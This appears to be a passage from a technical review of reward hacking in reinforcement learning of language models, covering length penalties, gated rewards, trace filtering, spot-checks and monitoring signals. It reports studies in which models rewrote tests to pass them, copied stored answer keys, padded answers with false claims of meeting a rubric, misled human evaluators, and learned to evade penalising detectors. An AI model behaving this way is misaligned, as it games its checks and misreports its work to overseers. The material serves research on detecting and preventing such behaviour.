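| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 68.39 |
| 1 / (a − y + 1) | 0.25 | 0.10 | 67.60 |
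| y / a | 0.50 | 0.25 | 67.79 |
| log y / log a | 0.61 | 0.44 | 68.05 |

All three penalties stopped the overlong lists and lowered the score by less than one point. That drop may not reflect a real loss in quality, because the test used the same kind of metric that the long lists had inflated. The first penalty also caused the reward to deteriorate during training, so Lian and colleagues recommend the other two. Those two averaged 68.05 and 68.00 over three repeated runs, which is too close to rank them.

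The logarithmic penalty, which they describe as the most lenient, can be the harshest when there is only one label. In that case log y is zero, so a list of two words earns nothing, while the other two penalties would leave half the reward. Developers who copy the formula should handle this case separately.

A length penalty also has to match the exploit. It would counter the padding that rubric judges and preference-based reward models tend to reward, but it would further favour a two-word response such as "Thought process:", and it can't detect a short list of wrong emotions. These formulas penalise only responses longer than a reference, which at least avoids rewarding the policy for writing too little.

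Lian and colleagues also tested a format term. It had little effect as the sole reward, which they attribute to supervised fine-tuning having already taught the model the format. Adding it to the emotion score gave better results than the emotion score alone, but using all five of the study's rewards together made performance worse. This supports adding terms sparingly, though a format term might interact differently with BERTScore or an LLM judge than with the emotion score.

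### Letting correctness control the neural reward

A correctness check can also determine when a learned reward is used. Agrawal and colleagues used a rule-based verifier whenever it accepted some of a group's answers and rejected others. They used step scores from a process reward model only when the verifier rejected every answer. The model could therefore only rank answers that had all failed, whereas the model in Huang and colleagues' hybrid verifier could overturn the rule-based result for a single answer.

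The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on MATH, with and without the gate. They tested multiplying the step scores into one reward for the whole response, and using them to give each step its own advantage. VeriGate is the second method combined with the gate. The table shows accuracy in percent, including on problems from AMC, an American mathematics competition.

| Reward | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AMC |
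|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based verifier only | 71.11 | 39.80 | 15.10 |
| Multiplied step scores, no gate | 31.16 | 14.20 | 3.61 |
| Multiplied step scores, with gate | 71.00 | 39.60 | 25.30 |
| Separate step scores, no gate | 67.70 | 34.00 | 7.23 |
| Separate step scores, with gate (VeriGate) | 72.10 | 41.60 | 27.71 |

Training with the multiplied step scores but without the gate gave 31.16% accuracy on GSM8K, compared with 71.11% for the verifier alone. These figures come from separate runs, not from one policy before and after it collapsed. In the ungated run, the step scores rose quickly while the share of correct answers hardly changed. Wrong responses with high step scores tended to be longer, have more steps and contain certain recurring stylistic words.

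The gate removed almost all of this damage, but the problem did not appear in every setting. A seven-billion-parameter policy reached 92.00% on GSM8K with the ungated step scores, compared with 92.33% with the verifier alone. The smaller policy, trained only on MATH problems that ordinary GRPO had failed to solve, reached 64.52% with the ungated scores, compared with 49.43% with the verifier. The verifier provides little signal on such problems, so even a flawed neural reward can help.

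Adding correctness to the step scores worked less well than using it as a gate. Agrawal and colleagues added the verifier's result to every step score with weights from 0 to 1. Higher weights did not consistently improve accuracy and sometimes lowered it, particularly on GSM8K and AMC.

VeriGate's method of scoring steps may let the policy gain by adding mediocre steps. Each step receives the sum of its own score and the scores of all later steps, which the method then normalises across the group. The first of ten steps that each score 0.5 receives 5.0, while the first of three steps that each score 0.9 receives only 2.7. VeriGate proves that adding the same amount to all of a group's summed scores, or multiplying them all by the same positive factor, has no effect. This does not rule out an exploit that makes one response score higher than the others.

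Such exploits remain possible on the hardest prompts, where the gate still lets the neural scores decide the update. After training on these prompts, the VeriGate policy scored 0.142 on a second process reward model not used in its training, compared with 0.033 for the policy trained on multiplied scores. The researchers interpret this as better reasoning. But the rule-based verifier accepted only 1.6% of the VeriGate policy's answers and 1.7% of the other policy's, so the evidence for an improvement on these prompts comes from another neural scorer.

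## Filtering the teacher traces used before reinforcement learning

A policy's first rollouts in reinforcement learning depend on its earlier training. Many developers first fine-tune the policy on teacher traces, which are worked responses from another model or an earlier checkpoint of the same one. They collect traces for a set of prompts and keep only those that pass a check. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) describes related methods that filter a model's own outputs. Some of these methods repeat the cycle of collecting, filtering and fine-tuning a few times.

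Filtering could reduce reward hacking by removing exploits that the policy would otherwise imitate. If the policy writes an exploit in 1.2% of its responses and the judge accepts it 90% of the time, the judge rewards the exploit about 2.8 times in a step of 256 rollouts. If filtering lowers the share of responses with the exploit to 0.1%, the judge rewards it about 0.23 times per step. Exploitation would then begin around step 1,200 instead of step 100, according to the rough rule from the experiments with planted exploits.

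Fine-tuning on good traces can also help the policy solve more problems without exploits. If each rollout has a 10% chance of being correct, about 43% of groups of eight contain no correct answer, so an exploit that the grader accepts in one of those groups has no correct answer to compete with. If fine-tuning raises the chance to 40%, fewer than 2% of groups do.

### The steps of a filter

Developers can combine several cheap checks, since each one misses something.

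| Check | What it removes | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Answer check by a rule program | Wrong answers, empty responses, lone brackets | Correct answers with bad reasoning or padding |
| Format check | Missing tags, cut-off responses | Empty claims in a well-formed response |
| Deduplication | Near-copies of the same response | One habit in many different wordings |
| Search for known exploits | Claims of meeting the rubric, edits to test files | Anything not on the list |

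Deduplication matters because a teacher may begin thousands of traces with the same phrase. If a judge rewards that phrase, the policy will already have seen it many times when reinforcement learning starts. Removing near-copies won't always fix this, so a developer can also count common openings and limit how many traces use each one.

An answer check also changes the mix of prompts. Suppose a developer collects one trace for each of 1,000 easy and 1,000 hard problems, and the teacher solves 95% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones. Hard problems then make up only 17% of the remaining examples. The policy therefore gets the least practice on the problems where reinforcement learning will have the fewest correct solutions to reward instead of exploits. With four independent attempts per hard problem, about 59% of the hard problems would have at least one correct trace.

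Filtering can also make a policy reluctant to answer. In *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.6-27B to handle customer-support requests. GPT-5.5 wrote the teacher traces. GRPO rewarded claims that were supported by the agent's retrieved evidence and covered verified points from human operators' replies. A GPT-5.5 judge then checked the text answers for unsupported claims and rule violations, which the researchers counted together as hallucinations.

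| Training | Text answers with hallucinations | Requests that received a text answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 72.3% |
| Fine-tuning on filtered traces | 13.6% | 60.2% |
| The same, followed by GRPO | 9.4% | 77.0% |
| GRPO alone | 8.6% | 88.9% |

The teacher gave text answers to 70.9% of requests, more than the fine-tuned model that imitated it. Some of the fine-tuned model's reticence seems to have remained after GRPO. In a live trial, professional assessors found critical errors in 3.1% of the conversations they reviewed from the fine-tuned model and 0.9% of those from the model trained with GRPO alone. However, the GRPO-only model's responses met the customer's need less often in the offline test (71.5% versus 80.4%). A filtered warm start therefore does not always improve the result, at least for a model that can already earn reward without one.

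### Filtering with the scorer that gives the reward

Traces for open-ended tasks can't be filtered by checking the answer, so developers may filter them with the judge that will later supply the reward. This favors traces that the judge wrongly scores highly. Suppose a teacher writes 1,000 traces, of which 300 are good, 650 are bad in ordinary ways and 50 exploit a flaw in the judge. If the judge accepts 95% of the good traces, 5% of the ordinary bad ones and 90% of the exploits, it keeps about 285 good traces, 33 bad ones and 45 exploits. Exploits have grown from 5% of the traces to 12%, and the judge will probably reward the same exploits again during reinforcement learning. Raising the acceptance threshold doesn't help if the exploits get top scores.

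*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) shows what can happen when a filter and a reward share a flaw. The reward in this experiment came from a test harness, the code that runs the tests, rather than from a neural model. In each problem, the policy must combine a few given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. It returns one file with its solution and another with the tests. A policy can cheat by changing the target or by rewriting the tests so that they always pass. The researchers measured the true reward by checking each solution against the original problem.

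The researchers collected about 16,000 traces from OpenAI's o4-mini, which sometimes rewrote the tests when it couldn't find a solution. They kept the 15,599 traces that passed the tests, as many developers would. About 1.2% of these traces, or fewer than 200, were hacks, which the filter could not remove because they passed the tests too.

In this environment, only two of eight models learned to hack with GRPO alone. Gupta and Joshi then fine-tuned the other six on the filtered traces and repeated GRPO. By their count, two of these six, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, began to hack within 100 steps. Both hacked in 80% to 90% of rollouts at their peak, and their true reward fell. Llama-3.1-8B hardly hacked. A small share of bad traces can therefore be enough to lead a model to hack during GRPO, but it wasn't enough for most of the models.

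The traces may also have taught a particular method of hacking. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost always rewrote the tests, as its teacher had done. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned to hack without traces, changed the target instead. These are different models, so the traces may not explain the whole difference.

Khalifa and colleagues then trained models on sets of 2,000 traces in which 5%, 10% or 20% were hacks. Three small models all hacked, and they started later when the share was 5%. Llama-3.2-3B eventually hacked about 80% of the time at every share, although it had stayed below 20% after training on the larger dataset. The 5% set contained only 100 hacks, fewer than the larger dataset, so the share of hacks seems to matter more than their number. The larger dataset also had about eight times as many honest solutions, which may have helped the model avoid hacking.

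Removing every hack from the original traces kept Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's hacking rate near zero throughout GRPO, and its true reward reached about 0.78, the highest of any remedy the researchers tried. A stern instruction not to touch the tests also stopped most hacking, but the true reward fell to zero. Penalising detected hacks during GRPO worked better and let the true reward recover.

The clean filter undid harm that the traces had caused, since this model hadn't hacked when it went straight to GRPO. The filter could also check every trace exactly, which developers can seldom do with open-ended tasks. Traces need checking only once, before training, so a developer with a neural reward could use a slower and more careful judge for them than for millions of rollouts, though the two judges may still share errors.

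Another filter looks for signs of hacking in how a trace affects the model. In *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026), researchers stopped training a policy before hacking took over, then applied such a filter to its traces. Of the traces the filter kept, 88% passed counterfactual tests, compared with 71% for an earlier detector based on how much reasoning a model needs to earn its reward. The remaining 12% may not all be hacks, but that share is ten times the contamination that caused trouble in *Countdown-Code*.

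### On-policy distillation as a warm start

Developers can also learn from a teacher without training on its complete answers. In on-policy distillation, the student writes a response and the teacher gives its own probabilities for the next token at every position in it. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's by minimising

KL = Σ p ln(p/q)

where p is the teacher's probability for a token and q is the student's. Suppose the teacher would continue with "because" 60% of the time and "since" 40% of the time, while the student's probabilities are 90% and 10%. The loss at that position is 0.6 ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.1), or 0.31. A written trace would contain just one of the two words and present it as the only right answer.

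In *OPD Before RL*, Wang and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning with on-policy distillation as the step before training with a rubric judge. In both cases, the teacher saw the rubric and the student didn't. The policy that started with supervised fine-tuning falsely claimed to meet its rubric in most responses, while the one that started with on-policy distillation rarely did.

The researchers suggest that the instructions they gave the teacher caused part of the problem. For the fine-tuning traces, they told it to maximise its rubric score without mentioning the rubric. Its answers may have claimed compliance alongside real content, and reinforcement learning could then have rewarded the claims even when the content was missing.

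Changing the instructions to the teacher didn't solve the problem. In another run, the researchers asked the teacher for a complete answer without demanding a high score, but the fine-tuned policy learned to write outlines instead. Its response to a question about why solid-state drives don't need defragmenting included the instruction "provide a quantitative example" and received full marks. By step 896, a search for lists of such instructions flagged 42.6% of the policy's responses, and stricter grading lowered its average score from 0.677 to 0.362. The search flagged few responses from the policy that had started with distillation.

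A second judge, GPT-4o-mini, graded policies on separate test prompts, with instructions not to credit bare claims. The distilled policies scored higher in all seven comparisons, by 0.014 to 0.108. The smallest gap, 0.829 against 0.815, was on science questions with the seven-billion-parameter policy. A larger gap would be expected if most of the other policy's answers were as empty as the flagged ones, so either the problem was less severe in the policy that GPT-4o-mini graded, or GPT-4o-mini missed some of it.

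Wang and colleagues also tested whether the choice of traces mattered. For each of 4,500 medical prompts, the teacher wrote eight responses, and Qwen3-32B, which later supplied the reward, scored them. The researchers fine-tuned one set of policies on the four best responses to each prompt and another on the four worst. After 300 steps of reinforcement learning, both sets had similar average scores from the same judge, so filtering with the reward judge brought no lasting gain in this test. The comparison doesn't show whether filtering made hacking more likely, because the researchers reported these policies' scores but not their false claims.

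They didn't test the simplest alternative, deleting traces that contain claims of compliance and fine-tuning on the rest, so it is unclear how much of distillation's advantage a phrase filter could provide. Distillation also requires the teacher's token probabilities throughout training, whereas a filter works on text a developer has already collected.

### How goblins spread through OpenAI's models

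Filtering is also useful when the teacher is an earlier version of the policy, because a habit can otherwise pass from one model to the next. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a case that began as a harmless quirk, with models putting creatures such as goblins and gremlins into their metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. The habit grew stronger with GPT-5.4.

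"Nerdy", a personality that users could select in ChatGPT, produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. Nerdy responses therefore averaged about 78 times as many mentions as other responses. The personality's instructions called for playful language, which could explain some of the difference.

OpenAI then used its coding agent, Codex, to compare training outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with other outputs for the same tasks. The reward for the Nerdy personality favoured outputs with the creature words in 76.2% of the audited datasets. OpenAI doesn't say how large the advantage was or whether the reward came from a reward model, an LLM judge or something else.

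The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but creature words increased by nearly the same proportion with and without them. *Countdown-Code* found a comparable spread between tasks. After Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained on arithmetic puzzles with fine-tuning and GRPO, a language-model judge flagged 38% of its passing HumanEval solutions as cheating, up from 3% for the original model. The trained model had learned to rewrite tests, but on HumanEval it wrote the expected outputs into its code.

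According to OpenAI, reusing model outputs created a feedback loop. The reward favoured playful responses, some of which mentioned goblins, so goblins became more common in the rollouts. When some of those rollouts became fine-tuning data, the next model learned the habit before its own reinforcement learning began. OpenAI found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin" in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, along with mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 used the words more than GPT-5.4, although OpenAI never released it with the Nerdy personality.

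OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured the creatures and filtered examples with creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5's training had started before OpenAI found the cause, so as a stopgap the company told Codex not to mention these or any other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reproduces the instruction.

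This account is plausible, but OpenAI doesn't report training a model without the reward or without the reused outputs, so outsiders can't tell how much of the spread came from fine-tuning data and how much from reinforcement learning. It is also unclear whether this was reward hacking in the strict sense, because OpenAI published no measure of quality that stalled or fell. The case shows how hard it can be to choose words for a filter. Most mentions of frogs in the data were legitimate, so a filter on every animal word would also have removed good answers about animals.

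### What filtering leaves behind

A phrase filter removes only the phrases on its list, and OpenAI could add goblins to its list only after people had noticed them. A filter based on outcomes needs no list, but it can still keep traces with harmful reasoning. The forum post *training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* describes an experiment with GPT-4o-mini on coding problems that each included one incorrect test. The researchers instructed the model to pass every test, even by treating particular inputs as special cases. They then kept only honest solutions, inspected them by hand and fine-tuned the model on them without the original instruction.

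The fine-tuned model hacked new problems of the same kind more often than before. Half of the honest traces mentioned the tests in their reasoning, and 32% included a stated intention to pass them, so the model may have learned to think about the tests even though the traces contained no hacks. Training on the same traces with the instruction left in reduced hacking. The traces in *OPD Before RL* had a similar mismatch, since the teacher's prompt included a rubric and an instruction to score well, while the student's contained only the question.

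The effect depended on the model. The same traces reduced hacking in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had already hacked often. The dataset also had only 146 traces, according to one of the researchers. Still, the result is a reason for developers to filter the reasoning as well as the answer, and to avoid collecting traces under instructions that encourage exploitation.

A student model may pick up traits from text that shows no sign of them. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes earlier work in which a teacher told to love cats wrote number sequences, and a student trained on those numbers sometimes came to prefer cats too. No phrase filter could find that preference in the numbers. The paper's title attributes the effect to LoRA, which trains only added weights, so it may not occur in every kind of fine-tuning. Models can also pick up habits before fine-tuning. Anthropic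 has studied whether documents that merely discuss reward hacking make a model more likely to do it. Filtering the teacher traces does not remove those documents.

Even perfect traces would determine only the model's starting point for reinforcement learning. Two models in *Countdown-Code* hacked without any fine-tuning, so they had no bad examples to copy. They found the exploit in their own rollouts, and the reward reinforced it.

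## Human spot-checks and other ways to detect exploitation during training

A policy can find an exploit in its own rollouts even if its earlier training was clean, so developers also need to monitor the run. The simplest method is a spot-check, in which a person reads a small sample of rollouts with their prompts and scores and judges whether each deserved its reward.

### How many rollouts to read, and which ones

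If a share p of the rollouts contains an exploit and a person reads n rollouts chosen at random, the chance of seeing at least one exploit is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

When 2% of rollouts contain the exploit, reading 50 gives a 64% chance of seeing it and reading 150 gives a 95% chance.

| Share of rollouts with the exploit | 50 read | 150 read | 500 read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 22% | 53% | 92% |
| 2% | 64% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
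| 10% | 99.5% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

The formula assumes that readers recognise the exploit every time they see it. If they recognise it only half the time, an exploit in 2% of rollouts is as hard to find as one in 1% that they always recognise, and reading 150 rollouts gives a 78% chance of finding it at least once. Reading more rollouts does not help if readers cannot recognise the exploit at all.

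Only a random sample shows how common a pattern is, but reviewers spend most of their time on it reading ordinary responses. Reading the highest-scoring rollouts can find exploits sooner. Suppose 2% of rollouts use an exploit that always gets the top score, and 20% of all rollouts get that score. One in ten top-scoring rollouts is then an exploit, so reading 50 of them gives a 99.5% chance of seeing at least one exploit. The gain is smaller with a judge that outputs only 0 or 1. If 2% of rollouts are again exploits, and the judge accepts 60% of all rollouts and 90% of the exploits, then exploits make up 3% of the accepted rollouts, and reading 50 of those gives a 78% chance. With GRPO, developers can sort by advantage instead of raw score, since the advantage determines how strongly the update reinforces a rollout.

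A third sample comes from rollouts on which two scorers disagree. Suppose a second judge rejects 80% of the exploits that the training judge accepts, and the two judges disagree on 8% of all other rollouts. Exploits then make up about 17% of the disagreements, and reading 15 of them gives a 94% chance of finding at least one exploit. But exploits that both judges accept never appear in this sample, so it can't replace the other two samples.

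The checks also have to be frequent. In CHERRL, Wang and colleagues planted biases in a rubric judge. In one medical run, the share of high-scoring outputs containing the rewarded phrases rose from 20% to 60% between steps 93 and 111. A developer who read samples every 100 steps could have seen almost none of the phrases at one check and outputs full of them at the next. In another run, a rewarded format took 140 steps to go from 20% to 30%.

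### What people notice and what they miss

People easily notice text that is empty, repetitive or odd. In Zhao and colleagues' failed run, the policy answered 94% of its questions with "Thought Process:", so reading one or two rollouts would have been enough to catch the problem. Gibberish, stray brackets and the same critique copied five times are about as easy to spot.

Readers are worse at catching responses that are fluent and on topic but wrong. To spot a false claim about a drug, they have to know the right answer or look it up. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) gave people between 3 and 10 minutes to judge whether an answer was correct. RLHF made the model's answers more convincing to these evaluators but no more accurate. Their false-positive rate rose by 24.1% on reading-comprehension questions and 18.3% on programming problems. In Zhou's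 later experiments, an LLM judge without a reference answer also accepted most wrong answers with some prompts, so replacing human evaluators with a model doesn't necessarily avoid the problem.

Human experts can sometimes catch flaws that an LLM judge misses in polished output. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes a program that would eventually crash because it kept reserving memory in a busy loop without releasing it. An LLM judge praised the program's conventional naming and rated its robustness 4 out of 5, while a human expert rated its robustness 1. This was a selected example, so it doesn't show how often experts do better.

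It also helps to tell readers what to look for. Five of the CHERRL researchers independently labelled 120 outputs from four runs for whether the planted habit was absent, emerging or dominant, without seeing the training step or the score. All five agreed on 85 outputs, and only one output received both "absent" and "dominant" labels. However, they had read a definition of the habit and practised on examples, and the study measured their agreement without testing whether they would have discovered the habit unprompted. OpenAI's testers had a harder task before the sycophantic GPT-4o update because nobody had asked them to look for flattery.

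To allow for these limits, a spot-check can give readers reference answers, sources and enough time to check claims. Readers can also compare responses to the same prompt from an early and a recent checkpoint, without knowing which is which. They can give an overall opinion before seeing the rubric or the score, because a reader who starts with an incomplete rubric may overlook the same faults as the judge.

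### Hidden checkers and training curves

A hidden rule checker is a program that scores some of the policy's responses but never affects the reward. Developers can set aside prompts with known answers, have the policy answer them at every checkpoint, and compare the program's score with the neural reward. If the reward keeps rising while the program's score stalls or falls, they should read the rollouts. For open-ended tasks, the program can check only some properties of a response, such as whether its citations exist or its code runs.

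The hidden set has to be large enough to distinguish a real decline from chance. A measured accuracy of 50% on 200 prompts has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, so a drop of two or three points could easily be chance. With 1,000 prompts, the standard error is 1.6 points. Wahi's report shows the same problem outside reinforcement learning, in systems that repeatedly rewrite a prompt to raise a score. Most of its hidden test sets had four to eight cases, so a single case changed the result by 12 to 25 points.

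Wahi also recommends canary cases, which no honest response can pass. The idea came from an accident in a set of 47 contract-review cases, one of which required the agent to report an ordinary full stop as a serious violation. Agents that passed all 47 had found answer keys stored on the computer and copied them. Without access to any files, the same system passed 68.1% of the cases.

Developers could adapt this to an LLM judge by pairing some monitoring prompts with wrong reference answers. A correct answer should then fail, while an empty opening phrase that the judge accepts on every question would still pass. Some judges solve the problem themselves and may accept the correct answer anyway, so developers would look for a rise above the starting policy's acceptance rate on these prompts. Nobody has tested this version during reinforcement learning, and it would miss exploits that depend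 on the content of the answer.

Response length and KL divergence are very easy to record, and sudden changes in them are a good reason to read some rollouts, but they don't identify exploitation by themselves. In Zhao and colleagues' run, responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens as the KL divergence surged. In the Scale AI experiments described in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, responses became longer in all four main runs.

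| Training judge | Growth in length, medicine | Growth in length, science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (less accurate) | 4.1 times | 2.4 times |
| GPT-OSS-120B (more accurate) | 2.8 times | 1.6 times |

Length grew more under the worse judge in both subjects. But it grew more in the medical run with the better judge than in the science run with the worse one, so no single limit on length would separate the two judges.

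Tracking the share of prompts on which every rollout gets full marks can also help detect exploitation. In *OPD Before RL*, Wang and colleagues found that at step 600 of their hacked run, the judge gave a perfect score to all eight responses on 41.2% of the prompts. Many of these responses only claimed to meet the rubric, though a high share can also mean that the policy has mastered the prompts.

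### Regrading and judges from other families

One way to detect exploitation is to grade stored rollouts again under stricter instructions. In *OPD Before RL*, the original judge regraded only the responses that a phrase search had flagged. It had to ignore bare claims of compliance and quote supporting text for each content criterion it marked as met. A separate check then removed credit if the quotation was missing, was only a heading, or merely asked for an answer.

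| Scoring stage | Average score of all 4,096 responses |
|---|---|
| Original grading | 0.830 |
| Regrading by the same judge | 0.422 |
| After checking the quotations | 0.404 |

The stricter instructions caused most of the fall, and checking the quotations contributed little. The instructions included both the demand for quotations and the warning about bare claims, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

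The method has two weaknesses. First, a phrase search finds only the habits on its list, and it raises false alarms. One of the study's rules flagged responses with at least five bullet points that began with words such as "Discuss" or "Provide", but plenty of good advice also fits that pattern. For a smaller set of test responses, the researchers avoided these problems by having GPT-4o-mini regrade everything. Second, a quotation proves only that a response contains a statement, not that the statement is true. Regrading is therefore good at finding missing content but, like a hurried human reading, poor at finding fluent errors.

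A judge from another model family can serve as a monitor because it may not share the training judge's weaknesses, but it also has to be accurate. When Scale AI's researchers compared candidate judges with their panel of three newer models on medical responses, GPT-OSS-20B agreed with the panel on 90.4% of verdicts and Qwen3-30B-A3B on only 61.9%. The Qwen model wrongly gave credit in 37.1% of all its verdicts, so it would have been a poor monitor for GPT-4o-mini, which was also lenient but less so.

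Adding more judges may not help much either. A panel that rejected a credit only when all three members did had a macro-F1 of 80.5 against medical experts' labels, about the same as each member alone, though requiring agreement should reduce false alarms. For routine monitoring, one accurate judge from another model family, with a human reading the disagreements, may be a better use of money than a panel.

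### The self-internalization gap

Scale AI's researchers also proposed a signal that needs no second judge. It measures how closely the policy's ordinary responses resemble those it writes when it can see the rubric. At each checkpoint, the policy receives the rubric along with each of 300 prompts and writes ten responses per prompt. The researchers then use the same policy to compute how probable those responses are with the rubric and without it. The self-internalization gap is the average of this difference over all responses:

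gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with the rubric

The gap is normally negative because the rubric makes these responses more likely. Suppose the average log-probability per token is −0.8 with the rubric and −1.1 without it. The gap is then −0.3, so a typical token is about 74% as likely without the rubric as with it. If the log-probability without the rubric later rises to −0.9, the gap shrinks to −0.1 and a typical token is about 90% as likely. The policy has then learned to write similarly with or without the rubric.

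Within each of the four main runs, the gap correlated with the panel's score at between 0.91 and 0.97. Any two curves that rise early and then flatten will correlate strongly, so the timing of the peaks is more informative. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the gap came closest to zero partway through the run and then levelled off or widened. In all four runs, the gap was closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. The training judge's own score peaked at or just before the end of every run, so it didn't indicate that training should stop earlier.

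The researchers repeated the medical run with GPT-4o-mini using larger policies. The gap and the panel gave the same best step for the 7-billion-parameter policy (250) and the 14-billion-parameter policy (200). For the 32-billion-parameter policy, the gap gave step 325 and the panel gave step 400. Choosing a checkpoint by the gap lost at most 0.13% of the panel's reward, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% when choosing by the training judge. The signal worked, but choosing a better checkpoint could gain little in these runs because the panel's score fell only slightly after its peak. A developer can't recognise a peak until training has passed it, so the method requires keeping earlier checkpoints.

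A shrinking gap would be meaningless if the responses written with the rubric were getting worse. The researchers checked for this in the two GPT-4o-mini runs, and the panel's scores for those responses stayed between 0.75 and 0.83 in medicine and between 0.65 and 0.69 in science. Longer responses don't explain the result either, because in each subject responses lengthened more in the run where the gap stopped closing.

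The gap can't show whether the rubric itself is incomplete. In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, the gap kept shrinking until the end of training, even though judges who did not see the rubric preferred the starting model's responses. The policy had come closer to satisfying the rubric, but this did not mean its answers were better.

### An agent that reads the training logs

A language-model agent can search far more rollouts than a person. Wang and colleagues built one for CHERRL and gave it the prompts, responses, rubrics and combined scores from each step, but not the separate record of the planted bonus. The agent can open checkpoints, count patterns, run Python code and keep notes on possible explanations. It usually compares early and late responses, picks a suspicious pattern and narrows down when it began to spread.

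The researchers tested the agent on the six runs where hacking occurred. They calculated the reference onset of hacking under 12 combinations of thresholds for the inflated score and the frequency of the planted feature. The table lists the most common reference onset, with the full range in brackets, and the estimate from the agent's best version, which used Qwen3.5-plus.

| Training prompts and planted bias | Reference onset (step) | Agent's estimate | Error |
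|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct, specific words | 116 (115–161) | 132 | 16 late |
| VerInstruct, three-part format | 301 (301–443) | 383 | 82 late |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 482 | 4 late |
| HealthBench, blessing phrases | 68 (68–79) | 75 | 7 late |
| HealthBench, specific words | 91 (91–95) | 86 | 5 early |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 454 | 6 early |

The average error was 20 steps, mostly because of the format bias, which spread so gradually that its onset is hard to define. Four of the estimates fell within the reference range, and the other two missed it by 5 and 6 steps. In four of the runs for which the researchers report costs, the agent's computing cost about five cents per run.

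A simpler monitor read three responses at each of 16 evenly spaced steps and judged each step separately. It raised no alarm in any of the three HealthBench runs, and showing it the scores didn't help. Claude Code, a general coding agent, found hacking in all six runs using the same Qwen model, with an average error of 33 steps. Most of its disadvantage relative to the specialised tools came from one run, so the benefit of those tools is uncertain.

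These results show that the agent can work out when past hacking occurred. Wang and colleagues did not test it on the two CHERRL runs without hacking, so its false-alarm rate is unknown. It also had each run's complete log, including late responses in which the habit was obvious, whereas during live training it would have to recognise the habit from its first weak signs. Its descriptions of the hacking were less reliable than its dates. For the medical run, in which the model added blessing phrases, the agent reported padding with commentary. A developer who changed the reward on that basis might have left the real bias in place.

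Wang and colleagues suggest that human auditors work as the agent does, measuring a suspected behavior at widely spaced checkpoints and then reading closely around the point where it starts to increase. The middle checkpoints matter because, in an early trial with a different model, the agent compared mainly the first and last steps and so dated the onset to step 631, the end of the run, instead of step 116.

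### How much checking helps

None of these experiments compared training runs with and without human spot-checks, so they don't show how much damage the checks prevent. The CHERRL researchers measured whether people agree about a known habit. In a separate test, two of them scored responses from 24 training steps by hand, and their scores differed from the clean judge's by an average of 0.095 on a 0-to-1 scale. That supports using the judge as a reference, but it doesn't show whether reading rollouts improves the policy.

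In one of Wahi's cases, a system tuning a judge's prompt replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. The new judge's output was unreadable, so the software silently recorded a 3 for everything. Those scores happened to be closer to the reference ratings than the original judge's, so the system chose the broken prompt. Wahi writes that only a human audit caught the mistake, but also lists the incident among 13 that automatic checks rejected or reversed. Even if a person did find it first, one success doesn't show how many failures people missed. People can miss a good deal, as when OpenAI's goblins spread through several models before the company traced their cause.

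A controlled test of human spot-checks would be fairly easy to set up in CHERRL. Researchers could give readers samples from runs with and without a planted bias, without naming the bias, and record how soon they noticed it and how often they raised false alarms. They could then stop or repair some of the runs when readers objected and compare the final policies.

### When a detector enters the reward

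The main objection to subtracting a penalty whenever a detector finds an exploit is that the detector becomes part of the proxy reward, so training pushes the policy towards whatever the detector misses. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, found that policies can learn to evade even highly accurate detectors when they are penalised for detected exploits.

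The self-internalization gap is a useful signal, but it could become misleading if a policy were trained to minimise it. The policy could reach a gap of zero, the best possible value, by ignoring the rubric entirely. Penalties can sometimes work. *Countdown-Code* found that penalising detected hacks let the true reward recover, but it used an arithmetic task in which a program could check every solution exactly. A judge cannot assess open-ended answers with that certainty.

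Developers can avoid most of this pressure by using a detector only to decide when to stop, return to an earlier checkpoint or repair the scorer. Choosing among 20 checkpoints still favours those that fool the detector, but far less than training on millions of rollouts scored by it would. Repeated repairs add to the pressure, because the exploits that survive are those the detector misses. One check is therefore worth keeping unused until the end.

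Similarly, retraining the reward model on human readers' verdicts teaches the policy to satisfy those readers. This is how the answers in Wen and colleagues' experiments became more convincing without becoming more accurate. Different readers should do the final check, with reference answers and more than ten minutes for each response.
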